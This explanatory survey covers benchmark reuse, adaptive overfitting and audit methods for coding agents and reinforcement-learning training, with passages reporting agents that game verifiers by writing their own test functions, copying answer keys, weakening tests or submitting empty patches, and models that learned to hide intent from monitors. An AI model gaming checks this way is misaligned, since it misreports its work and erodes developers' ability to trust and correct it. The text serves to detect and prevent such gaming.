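This calculation fails if the developer designs the second variant after seeing the first one's score. The second variant then depends on the test items, so they are no longer an independent sample for judging it. Adaptive data analysis is the study of how to draw valid conclusions in this situation.

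In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to demonstrate this problem. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets. It scored over 63% on both, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data. Because they had used the held-out set to choose the attributes, it no longer gave a fair estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

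One remedy is to count every variant the loop could have produced. Any given sequence of earlier results fixes the next variant in advance, so the formula still works if $k$ includes the variants from all possible sequences. Less detailed feedback allows fewer sequences, which keeps the test informative for longer. Suppose the test has 500 items and the loop runs for 50 rounds. If the test returns exact scores, each result has 501 possible values and the 95% margin is about 56 points. If it returns only "better" or "not better", the margin is about 20 points.

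### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the developer can inspect freely and a holdout set that only the algorithm can access. Its operator sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget $B$ for overfitting. When the developer asks how accurate a variant is, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the variant's accuracy on both sets.
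2. If the difference is below the threshold, to which the algorithm has added a little random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout accuracy plus noise, reduces $B$ by 1 and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. It stops answering when $B$ reaches zero.

In the second step, the developer learns only that the two accuracies roughly agree. The third step reveals more, so it uses noise to hide the influence of any single holdout item. Limiting each item's influence in this way is called differential privacy.

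Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted variants grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size.

The guarantee is much less useful for realistic tests. If a developer wants to ask 1,000 questions with a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten overfitted variants, the constants in the proof require about 69 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues used less noise and a lower threshold in their experiment than the proof needs, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% result. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 attributes did carry information about the label. The evidence that Thresholdout works in practice therefore comes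 more from experiments than from the theorem.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. It works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 point.
2. The algorithm scores each new submission on the hidden items.
3. If the submission beats the best published score by more than one step, the algorithm publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step.
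4. Otherwise, it publishes the old best score again.

With a step of 1 point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. This greatly limits the number of possible histories. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the published best score is wrong by at most about

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for $k$ submissions and $n$ items, up to a constant factor. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even for submissions fixed in advance.

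The worst-case guarantee is again loose for small tests. For 900 submissions on 500 items, it allows an error of more than 40 points at any step size. For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the step size automatically, publishing a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They call this rule mainly heuristic. In simulations with 4,000 hidden labels, the random-answer attack badly biased ordinary score reports but only slightly biased the scores from this version.

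They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on predicting photo quality, held on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, so it did no harm there, but the competition had little overfitting for it to prevent.

Later work found two weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same should apply if one team tunes an agent's harness and another tunes its weights, each with its own Ladder on the same items. If the teams share results, they are effectively one participant with two accounts, so a single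 Ladder should cover both levers.

### A promotion rule for self-improving agents

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to loops that may change an agent's prompt, code, tools or weights. It distinguishes three causes of false promotions, which are accepted changes that bring no real improvement. First, choosing the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck. Second, testing over many rounds creates more opportunities for a change to pass by chance. Third, later candidates depend on earlier results from the same test.

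Their method, REUSE, compares each candidate with the current agent on the same hidden tasks. It counts the tasks that only the candidate solves and those that only the current agent solves. If the candidate is no better, it has at most a one-half chance of being the one that solves each of these tasks. REUSE promotes a candidate only if its lead would be extremely unlikely under that assumption, and it reports only which candidate, if any, it promoted to the program proposing changes.

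In round $t$, after $p$ promotions and with $K$ candidates per round, the chance of error allowed for each comparison is

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of error allowed for the whole run. The binomial coefficient and $K^p$ count the possible promotion histories, and the remaining factor of $K$ covers the choice among the current candidates. If the proposer learns nothing else about the hidden tasks, and those tasks are an independent sample of the work, every promotion in the run is a real improvement with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

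Under REUSE, small improvements become harder to accept as rounds and promotions accumulate. Sun and colleagues derive an approximation for the smallest gain that REUSE reliably detects. With 10,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, $\alpha=0.05$ and a candidate whose results differ from the current agent's on a tenth of tasks, that gain is about 1.2 points in the first round and about 3.2 points by round 200, after five promotions. With 500 tasks, both figures would be about 4.5 times as large, and the figure for round 200 would exceed 10 points, the most that such a candidate could gain.

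Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies land by forest cover type. A small language model proposed changes to the program for 200 rounds, and they ran this test 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000. Under other promotion rules, up to 20.7% of promotions were false. REUSE made no false promotions, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. On this task, false promotions apparently did little lasting damage to the best competing methods. They would matter more to a developer who wants to know which changes worked, or whose later changes depend on earlier ones.

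### What the sealed-audit theorem proves

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, ask when a reward for improvement can be trusted. They fix a separate test, the audit, which the agent can't choose, alter or inspect. Let $\mathcal E(\theta_t)$ be the agent's average prediction error on the audit's full distribution of items after step $t$. The reward for each step is the reduction in this error, so the total reward is

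$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\mathcal E(\theta_{t-1})-\mathcal E(\theta_t)\bigr]=\mathcal E(\theta_0)-\mathcal E(\theta_T).$$

Everything between the first and last terms cancels, so the agent's total can't keep growing without a matching reduction in error. This requires a signed reward, meaning that a step that increases the error must reduce the agent's total. Suppose an agent's error rate alternates between 50% and 40%. With a signed reward, the agent earns nothing over a full cycle. If the reward counts only improvements, the agent earns 10 points per cycle and can increase its total without limit by forgetting and relearning the same thing.

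A real audit has a finite number of items. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between measured and true error for any agent the search could reach. Since only the first and last errors count, the measured improvement exceeds the true one by at most $2\Delta$, however long the search lasts. If there are $N$ such agents and errors lie between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

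$$\Delta\le R\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Mittal and Gupta verified the cancellation and the $2\Delta$ bound in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer. The algebra is simple, and the difficulty lies in $N$, the number of possible agents. With 900 possible agents and 500 pass/fail items, measured improvement exceeds true improvement by at most 20.5 points, at 95% confidence. If the optimiser can write any 125 characters of prompt, at 8 bits each, the bound rises to about 167 points, which is useless because a pass rate can't rise by more than 100 points. Weight training usually allows far more possible agents than that.

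Mittal and Gupta write that adaptivity over time adds no penalty once the audit controls the whole class of agents. That is true, but adaptivity enlarges the class the audit must control. In one of their experiments, an attacker who saw only scores made 8,000 queries to an audit with 200 items. The attacker's measured improvement exceeded the true improvement by 3.24 units of prediction error, about twice the permitted 1.64, in all 20 runs. The permitted figure matches the formula for 8,000 models fixed in advance. The attack doesn't contradict the theorem, because $N$, the number of models in the class, has to include every model the feedback could have led to, not just the models tested.

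Scoring a fresh random part of the audit each time limited the excess to 1.37. Rounding the scores, using the Ladder or releasing only one result reduced it to zero. With exact scores, the attack worked in every run on audits of up to 800 items but failed in every run on audits of 3,200 or more.

The title's claim of resistance to Goodhart's law applies only to these limits on unearned reward. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show the audit covers everything a developer cares about.

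### Privately tested variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores language models by having people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they chose. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. The abstract of the later conference version refers to one unnamed provider that tested 27 variants before releasing a model that ranked second.

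Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality to estimate the benefit. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since more variants should give a larger gain.

They also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The uncertainty intervals are roughly 20 points either way and overlap, so the difference is ordinary sampling error. But a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that error. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, and that difference may be partly real.

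LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the variance in the simulation was arbitrary. According to its own analysis, the advantage was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive. It also denied favouring large companies, saying its published policy let any provider test as many variants as capacity allowed.

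If the intervals for the identical models are 95% intervals, the standard error is a little over 10 points. With that standard error, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 21 points too high, which is between the two estimates. More votes per variant or correlated errors would reduce this excess.

LMArena is right that new votes remove luck, and that picking the variant people like best is a legitimate use of testing. But the objection to publishing only the best score still holds until those votes arrive. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) partly addresses this by marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release.

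Collecting new votes doesn't correct for a model that has learned to please Arena voters at the expense of other qualities. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a language model, so the result may not apply to human votes. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on it.

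### Little overfitting in older benchmarks

Reuse did surprisingly little harm to older benchmarks, given how much it can do in theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily reused image benchmarks, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than a point on the new ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting to the old tests would produce. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder images. An earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), reached a similar conclusion.

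Kaggle competitions provide another check because their final ranking uses a private part of the test, on which participants get no scores until the end. A 2019 meta-analysis by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in these competitions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move together, with exceptions. One exception came from a competition on Higgs boson data, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). A team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one.

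Several things may explain the good results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to shared mistakes, which make many submissions behave like far fewer independent ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who check only whether they beat the previous best are effectively following the Ladder. Luck also inflates scores less on large tests. The best of 900 independent variants, each with a true accuracy of 70%, would score about 0.7 points too high on 50,000 items, compared with 6.6 on 500 items.

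### Whether this holds for automated search

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested another explanation, that successful methods are usually simple to describe. They had an AI agent improve models on eight datasets using only validation scores. A second program summarised the winning method in a short prompt, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the method from that prompt without the validation data. If the gain depended on quirks of the validation items, a short prompt couldn't contain enough information to reproduce it.

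Prompts of 32 tokens (short pieces of text) largely preserved performance. In one language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, but 8 were too few. The agents also did at least as well when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best. With 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and seven improvements, this limited feedback keeps the error in the final accuracy to about 4.7 percentage points with 95% confidence.

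When the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Short prompts did not reproduce these gains.

The older findings therefore seem to extend to automated search if the test is large, the agent can't read it, and the search is short. Agent-tuning loops often use much smaller tests, such as the 53 validation questions in Qi and colleagues' experiment with VACE. Bertran and colleagues' results also don't cover loops that make thousands of submissions.

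A developer who wants to give the search detailed feedback can keep a separate test for the end. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) calls this "certify-after-search", as opposed to restricting access during the search. The developer freezes the chosen agent and runs it on the final test once. If the developer resumes tuning after a disappointing result, the final test has become part of the search, and the next certification needs new test items.

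## Auditing a sample of successes with a stronger check

Some wrong patches pass by exploiting a gap in the scoring rule, and new test items don't expose them. A developer can find them by auditing a sample of the passing patches with a check that is impractical to run on every patch, such as a much larger test suite or an expert's review.

### Why the evaluator's own record isn't enough

If 75% of the repair agent's patches pass, the pass rate is the same whether all of those patches are correct or only half are. More detailed records don't reveal the difference. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They compare two cases with the same verifier, prompts, starting model and random choices. In one case every accepted answer is correct, and in the other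 some are wrong. Training depends only on the verdicts, so both cases produce the same answers, updates and logs, down to every probability and gradient. A monitor that reads only the log must therefore give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one.

Even if we know that some passes are false, no method that uses only the log can guarantee fewer false passes without losing correct answers. Suppose the accepted answers fall into two groups, and the log fits equally well with either group being the correct one. Any change that removes false passes if one group is correct would remove correct answers if the other group is.

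This limit doesn't apply to someone who knows more about the task. A person who opens a "compiler" and finds a table of test inputs can tell that it's wrong because they know what compilers do. An audit adds this kind of knowledge to the evaluation by examining passing results one at a time.

Auditing successes with a stronger check can also change the results considerably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study that added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 patches that the original tests had wrongly passed. Correcting those verdicts changed 40.9% of the entries on a smaller version of the benchmark and 24.4% on a human-screened version.

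### How many passes to audit

If a share $h$ of the passes is false and the developer audits $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false pass is

$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass, a developer needs 59 audits if 5% of all passes are false, and 299 if 1% are. The number needed is roughly $3/h$, where $h$ is the fraction of passes that are false, so rare false passes take many audits to find. If 59 audits find none, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all passes are false.

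A small set of passes needs fewer audits. If 140 patches passed and seven of those passes are false, 48 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Estimating the share of false passes takes more work than detecting one. If 100 audits find ten false passes, the true share could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%.

The formula assumes that the developer samples at random from all the passes. Suppose the agent fixes each of 100 bugs ten times, every attempt passes, and the tests for five of the bugs accept anything. Auditing 60 passes drawn from the whole set has about a 96% chance of finding a false one. A developer who saves time by choosing six bugs and auditing all ten patches for each has only a 27% chance, because those 60 audits cover six sets of tests.

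False passes can also cluster in time. If the agent first finds a shortcut in round 80, an audit of the first 50 rounds can't detect it. The developer should spread audits across the run and repeat them after changing a lever. Once an audit finds a false pass, clustering is useful because the developer can search the other passes for the same shortcut.

If an auditor catches only a share $s$ of the false passes it examines, $hs$ replaces $h$ in the formula. With $h=5\%$ and $s=50\%$, the developer needs 119 audits instead of 59. If the auditor can't recognise a certain kind of false pass, running more audits won't find it.

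False alarms cause a different difficulty. Suppose 1% of the passes are false, and the auditor flags 90% of those and 5% of the correct ones. Only about 15% of the flagged patches are then false passes. A developer who knows both error rates can still estimate the true share from the share flagged. If $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{share flagged}-f}{s-f}.$$

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) shows how large these errors can be when weaker models audit coding agents. The audit reached a verdict on 91% of the 32 runs used to design the method. It caught ten of the eleven cases it was meant to catch, but 24% of its verdicts were wrong. Some of the tests it generated were stricter than the task required, and others were too lenient. Rerunning 18 of the failed tests in a more faithful environment produced no further verdicts, so the tests themselves were at fault.

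### Random and targeted samples

A random sample estimates how common false passes are, but it may find few of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passes are false, and 30 of those are among 100 patches that look suspicious, perhaps because they mention particular test inputs. Auditing 50 random passes would find two or three false ones on average, while auditing 50 of the suspicious patches would find about 15. But the 30% rate among the suspicious patches would be a poor estimate of the overall rate, which is 5%.

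The developer can get both benefits by auditing half of the suspicious patches and one in twenty of the rest. The developer then weights each false pass found by the inverse of its chance of selection, so it counts as two if the patch was suspicious and twenty otherwise. On average, the audits find 15 false passes among the suspicious patches and one among the rest, which gives the correct total of 50. The estimate is noisy, though, because finding one more false pass among the rest adds 20 to it.

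When a loop edits the harness, the bugs that newly pass are a natural target for the audit. If the pass rate on 200 bugs rises from 50% to 60%, at least 20 bugs pass that didn't before, and auditing their patches directly tests whether the gain is real. This would miss a bug that had a sound patch under the old harness but passes with a wrong one under the new harness, so the developer should also audit some of the bugs that passed both times.

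A targeted check can also be practical to run on everything. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, two language models examine every run for four warning signs, including empty patches and weakened tests, without having to solve the task. Five of the seven agents showed such behaviour in at most 1.5% of runs. Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 did more often, and *TensorBench* treats their pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7% as looser upper limits on real success. The check isn't designed to find patches that are simply wrong in ways the tests don't cover.

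### Using audits to correct training

Audits can also supply a training signal. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters receives six digits and a rule for replacing each with two others. The correct answer has twelve digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt contains a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model can pass with a wrong answer by copying the hint.

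The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints, and answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with and without audits. The table gives results on test prompts, averaged over five runs for each kind of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
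| Verifier only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Audits of every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Audits of a random quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Correctness can fall while acceptance rises because the verifier gives correct answers and false passes the same reward. In the simplest model, with one correct answer, one false pass and one rejected answer, the false pass gains on the correct answer whenever it is already more probable, because training reinforces the answers the model samples more often. At the start of the experiment, 39% of answers were false passes and 30.5% were correct. A real model can behave differently, since making one answer more probable also affects others. In the group's simulations with a simpler policy, correctness rose throughout when false passes were initially 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they were 30%, and fell throughout when they were 50%.

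The audits show which accepted answers are false. The algorithm uses these labels to estimate which change to the weights would make false passes more likely, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Before applying this correction, it removes the part that would change the acceptance rate. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, correct answers must then replace any false passes that the correction removes. The theorem guarantees this at a given moment if the correction is stronger than the verifier's pressure towards false passes and the audits cover every false pass the model produces.

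Auditing only some successes can be enough if discouraging the false passes it catches also discourages the others. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers took 72 audits per run instead of about 293. Each false pass found counted four times as much, and any accepted answer could be selected. The group's neural-network simulations instead audited a fixed set of answers, and false passes stayed common when that set included few of them. Coverage therefore depends on which answers can be audited as well as how many are.

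The results come from a task built around one easy shortcut, and the audits were never wrong. Leaving out the step that protects the acceptance rate worked about as well in the end, with 98.4% correct under full auditing, but correctness rose more slowly at first.

### Which passes to audit first

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how to use a limited number of audits during training. They use GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and learns to make those with above-average rewards more probable. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of rewards in the group.

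In a group of 16, a false pass has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 1.68 if it is one of four and 0.56 if it is one of twelve. An unaudited false pass therefore does the most damage in groups with few passes. Li and colleagues' method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked a set fraction of all passes.

They also change what a caught false pass costs. Let $a$ be the reward for a pass and $b$ the reward for a failure. Treating a caught false pass as a failure, with reward $b$, seems natural, but it can waste the audit. In one of their environments $a=3.5$ and $b=0.5$. Take a group with four false passes and twelve failures:

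- Without an audit, the average reward is 1.25. The false passes are 2.25 above it and the failures 0.75 below, so training favours the false passes.
- If the caught false passes get $b$, all 16 rewards are 0.5, and the group has no effect on training.
- If they get $2b-a=-2.5$, the average is −0.25. The false passes are now 2.25 below it and the failures 0.75 above, so the original push is exactly reversed.

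The reversal is exact only if every pass in the group is false and all the other answers have reward $b$.

Their main theorem covers a single update with the model held fixed. It compares auditing methods by the total advantage that remains on false passes. These methods all audit whole groups, choose them only by number of passes, and give every caught false pass the same reward. The theorem assumes that, apart from chance, the mix of correct answers and false passes in a group depends only on its number of passes. It also assumes that the benefit per audit is never negative and does not increase with the number of passes. Under these conditions, starting with the groups that have the fewest passes leaves the least advantage on false passes for a given expected number of audits.

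A better single update doesn't guarantee better training, so Li and colleagues also ran experiments. In the LeetCode environment, a model with 4 billion parameters solves programming problems and can cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader then runs. At the start, about a quarter of its answers were false passes. The table gives the share of false passes in the last ten of 40 training steps. "Seeds" are separate training runs.

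| Passes audited | Reward when caught | Seeds | False passes at the end |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 1 | 53.4% |
| A random third, one by one | $2b-a$ | 3 | 45.6–55.8% |
| A third, in random groups | $2b-a$ | 3 | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third, fewest passes first | $2b-a$ | 3 | Near zero |
| A fifth, fewest passes first | $2b-a$ | 2 | 0.12% and 0.27% |
| A tenth, fewest passes first | $2b-a$ | 2 | 40.2% and 45.0% |
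| The eight groups with fewest passes | $b$ | 1 | 46.4% |
| The eight groups with fewest passes | $2b-a$ | 1 | 0.04% |

With a budget of a third of all passes, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first used 53% as many audits as auditing groups in random order, over three seeds. It used fewer because the total number of passes fell once the false ones had disappeared, which reduced the budget. In a second environment, with arithmetic puzzles, the method used 28% as many audits as auditing every pass, and accuracy on new problems stayed within about two percentage points of that achieved with full auditing, again over three seeds.

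The choice of reward mattered as much as the choice of groups. When Li and colleagues gave caught false passes a reward of $b$, 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of answers were still false in three seeds, even though they audited every pass in LeetCode. A rule designed to leave even less advantage on false passes did worse in training than the simple method, so the theorem's measure is better at predicting whether cheating will decline than at ranking methods.

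### When random audits suffice

Economists have studied a similar problem since Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, in which an investor can learn how a borrower's project turned out only by paying for an inspection. If the investor can't inspect at random, the best contract sets a fixed repayment and calls for an inspection only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it, because the borrower could gain by making that claim falsely. The repair agent gains by falsely appearing to succeed, so its passes are the results to audit.

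However, inspecting every suspicious report can be wasteful. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) studies taxpayers whose income the authorities can observe only at a cost. According to the abstract of the working-paper version, in very general circumstances it is best to audit some reports at random and reward audited taxpayers who told the truth.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for training. An agent that can't fix a bug gets $b$ for failing honestly. If it makes a false pass instead, it gets $a$ when nobody audits it and $c$ when an audit catches it. With an audit probability of $p$, the false pass earns less on average than an honest failure only if

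$$p>\frac{a-b}{a-c}.$$

With $c=b$, the right side is 1, so even auditing every pass only makes a false pass as bad as a failure. With $c=2b-a$, the developer must audit more than half of the passes to make a false pass worse than a failure. Li and colleagues randomly audited only a third, so a false pass in LeetCode was still worth about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for a failure, which helps explain why those audits didn't work. Moya and colleagues succeeded with a random quarter because they gave each false pass they caught proportionally more weight and made the whole correction at least as large as the ordinary training step.

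Larger penalties don't always solve the problem. With $c=-11.5$, randomly auditing more than 20% of passes should be enough in LeetCode, but at 40%, auditing passes one by one ended with 13.7% false passes in one of two seeds, and auditing whole random groups failed in both. GRPO limits the effect of any penalty because it divides by the spread of rewards. In a group of 16, no advantage can fall below −3.75. If one caught answer gets an enormous penalty, every other answer in the group gets an advantage of about +0.25, including any false passes that the audit missed.

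Random audits are therefore a sufficient deterrent when the penalty is large enough for the audit rate and is applied in the training update. Measuring a finished agent requires no penalty, since nothing is being trained. When audits are too scarce for simple random selection, combining them with other measures may work better. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) analyses how to divide a good among several claimants when only some of them can be checked. The best scheme in that setting combines targeted random audits with changes to what the claimants receive.

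### Canaries

Wahi plants unpassable cases, which he calls "canaries", in test suites. Their reference answers are deliberately wrong, so a pass suggests that the agent has seen the answer key. For example, a bug report might ask for 8% tax on a $50 order, while the canary's test expects $4.37 instead of $4.00, a number no sensible patch would produce.

Wahi recommends one canary per test suite. In about fifty rounds of prompt optimisation, his automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, one of them because of a canary. Checking the canary is safer than checking for a perfect score, since an agent might copy the canary's answer and still fail another item.

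Wahi doesn't report a false-alarm rate. Honest agents can pass a canary if its wrong answer is a common mistake or one of a few multiple-choice options, or if a lenient judge accepts the right answer anyway. If an honest agent has a 2% chance of passing each canary, ten independent canaries give an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two passes before raising an alarm reduces this to 1.6%.

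Canaries also miss a lot of gaming. If an agent copies the key on a random fifth of the items, one canary has only a 20% chance of exposing it, though ten have an 89% chance. Wahi acknowledges that an exploit could be designed to fail the canary and avoid detection. Canaries can't detect gaming that doesn't involve the key. The calendar patch that works only for the tested date would fail a canary and go undetected, as would a correct fix copied from the internet.

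Canaries must not count towards the score used for tuning. Otherwise the optimiser would reward the wrong answer, and the agent might learn it without any leak.

### When the audit becomes part of the target

Once audit results affect the reward, training optimises against both the test suite and the audit. Any false pass that both accept still earns the full reward. Suppose 8% of passes are false in a way the audit catches and 2% in a way it misses. Training might eliminate the first kind while the second grows to 10%. The false-pass rate measured by the audit would then fall from 8% to zero, although 10% of passes would still be false.

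Li and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect auditor would push the model towards the errors it misses, and they cite earlier work in which models trained against a monitor learned to hide their intent. Their own experiments can't reveal this problem, because they use the same verifier to correct the training and to measure the result. This matters less for the arithmetic puzzles, where the verifier checks the numbers exactly, than for programs, where even a full test suite can miss errors.

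A developer can reduce the pressure by using audits only to stop a run or reject a version, without feeding the results into the reward. Versions are still selected for passing the audit, however. If bad versions each have a 5% chance of passing, a developer who keeps submitting them until one passes has a 64% chance of accepting one within 20 attempts. Explaining each rejection adds to the problem. Wahi's system lets a prompt optimiser revise a rejected change up to three times while seeing the reviewer's earlier objections. He concedes that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only suit the reviewer better.

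If an agent can't predict which answers will be audited, it can't save its good behavior for those answers. Unpredictable selection also helps when no agent is planning anything. In Li and colleagues' runs with the weaker penalty $b$, the share of false passes in groups where at least 12 of the 16 answers passed rose from about half to over 80%. Audits of the groups with the fewest passes then found no more false passes than random audits would have. With the penalty $2b-a$, cheating collapsed before it could spread in this way. A developer who targets the groups with the fewest passes should still audit a few others at random. But random selection doesn't fix the auditor's blind spots, because the auditor accepts the same kinds of false passes in every group.

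A second layer of audits should never affect training or the choice of versions. It should apply a different check to a random sample of all passes, including those the first layer approved. This sample can be small compared with the first layer's. If training produces 10,000 passes and the first layer audits 3,000, a second layer of 299 has a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass when 1% are false, provided its check recognises them. If the developer changes the training because of what the second layer finds, the next version needs a new sample, as with a final test. A clean second audit is still misleading if both layers rely on the same mistaken success criterion.

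## Keeping the success criterion valid over time

Suppose the specification for the calendar program says it must handle dates up to 2030, and auditors check every passing patch against it. A patch that fails in 2031 will pass every audit. The auditors have done their job, but the specification doesn't describe what users need. To find this mistake, somebody has to audit the success criterion as well as the results.

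A criterion can be wrong from the start, as this one is, or stop being informative as systems improve. Once the best agents solve every sound item, only the faulty items can distinguish them. The task may also change while the criterion stays the same. If the program's users start scheduling meetings across time zones, a test suite written for a single office no longer covers their work.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

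OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit to learn whether the slowdown came from the models or the problems.

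OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

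The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Tests that reject correct patches are one cause of such failures. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full set, but the true share could be higher because the other 362 problems weren't audited. Choosing problems the model failed was also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong patches, because a model appears to solve those problems.

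If nobody could fairly solve any of the 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. But a model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes.

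OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about the problems. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of repairing it, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months. Within eight months, leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Having found many faults in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in a similar way and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

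An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement on each. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgements 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

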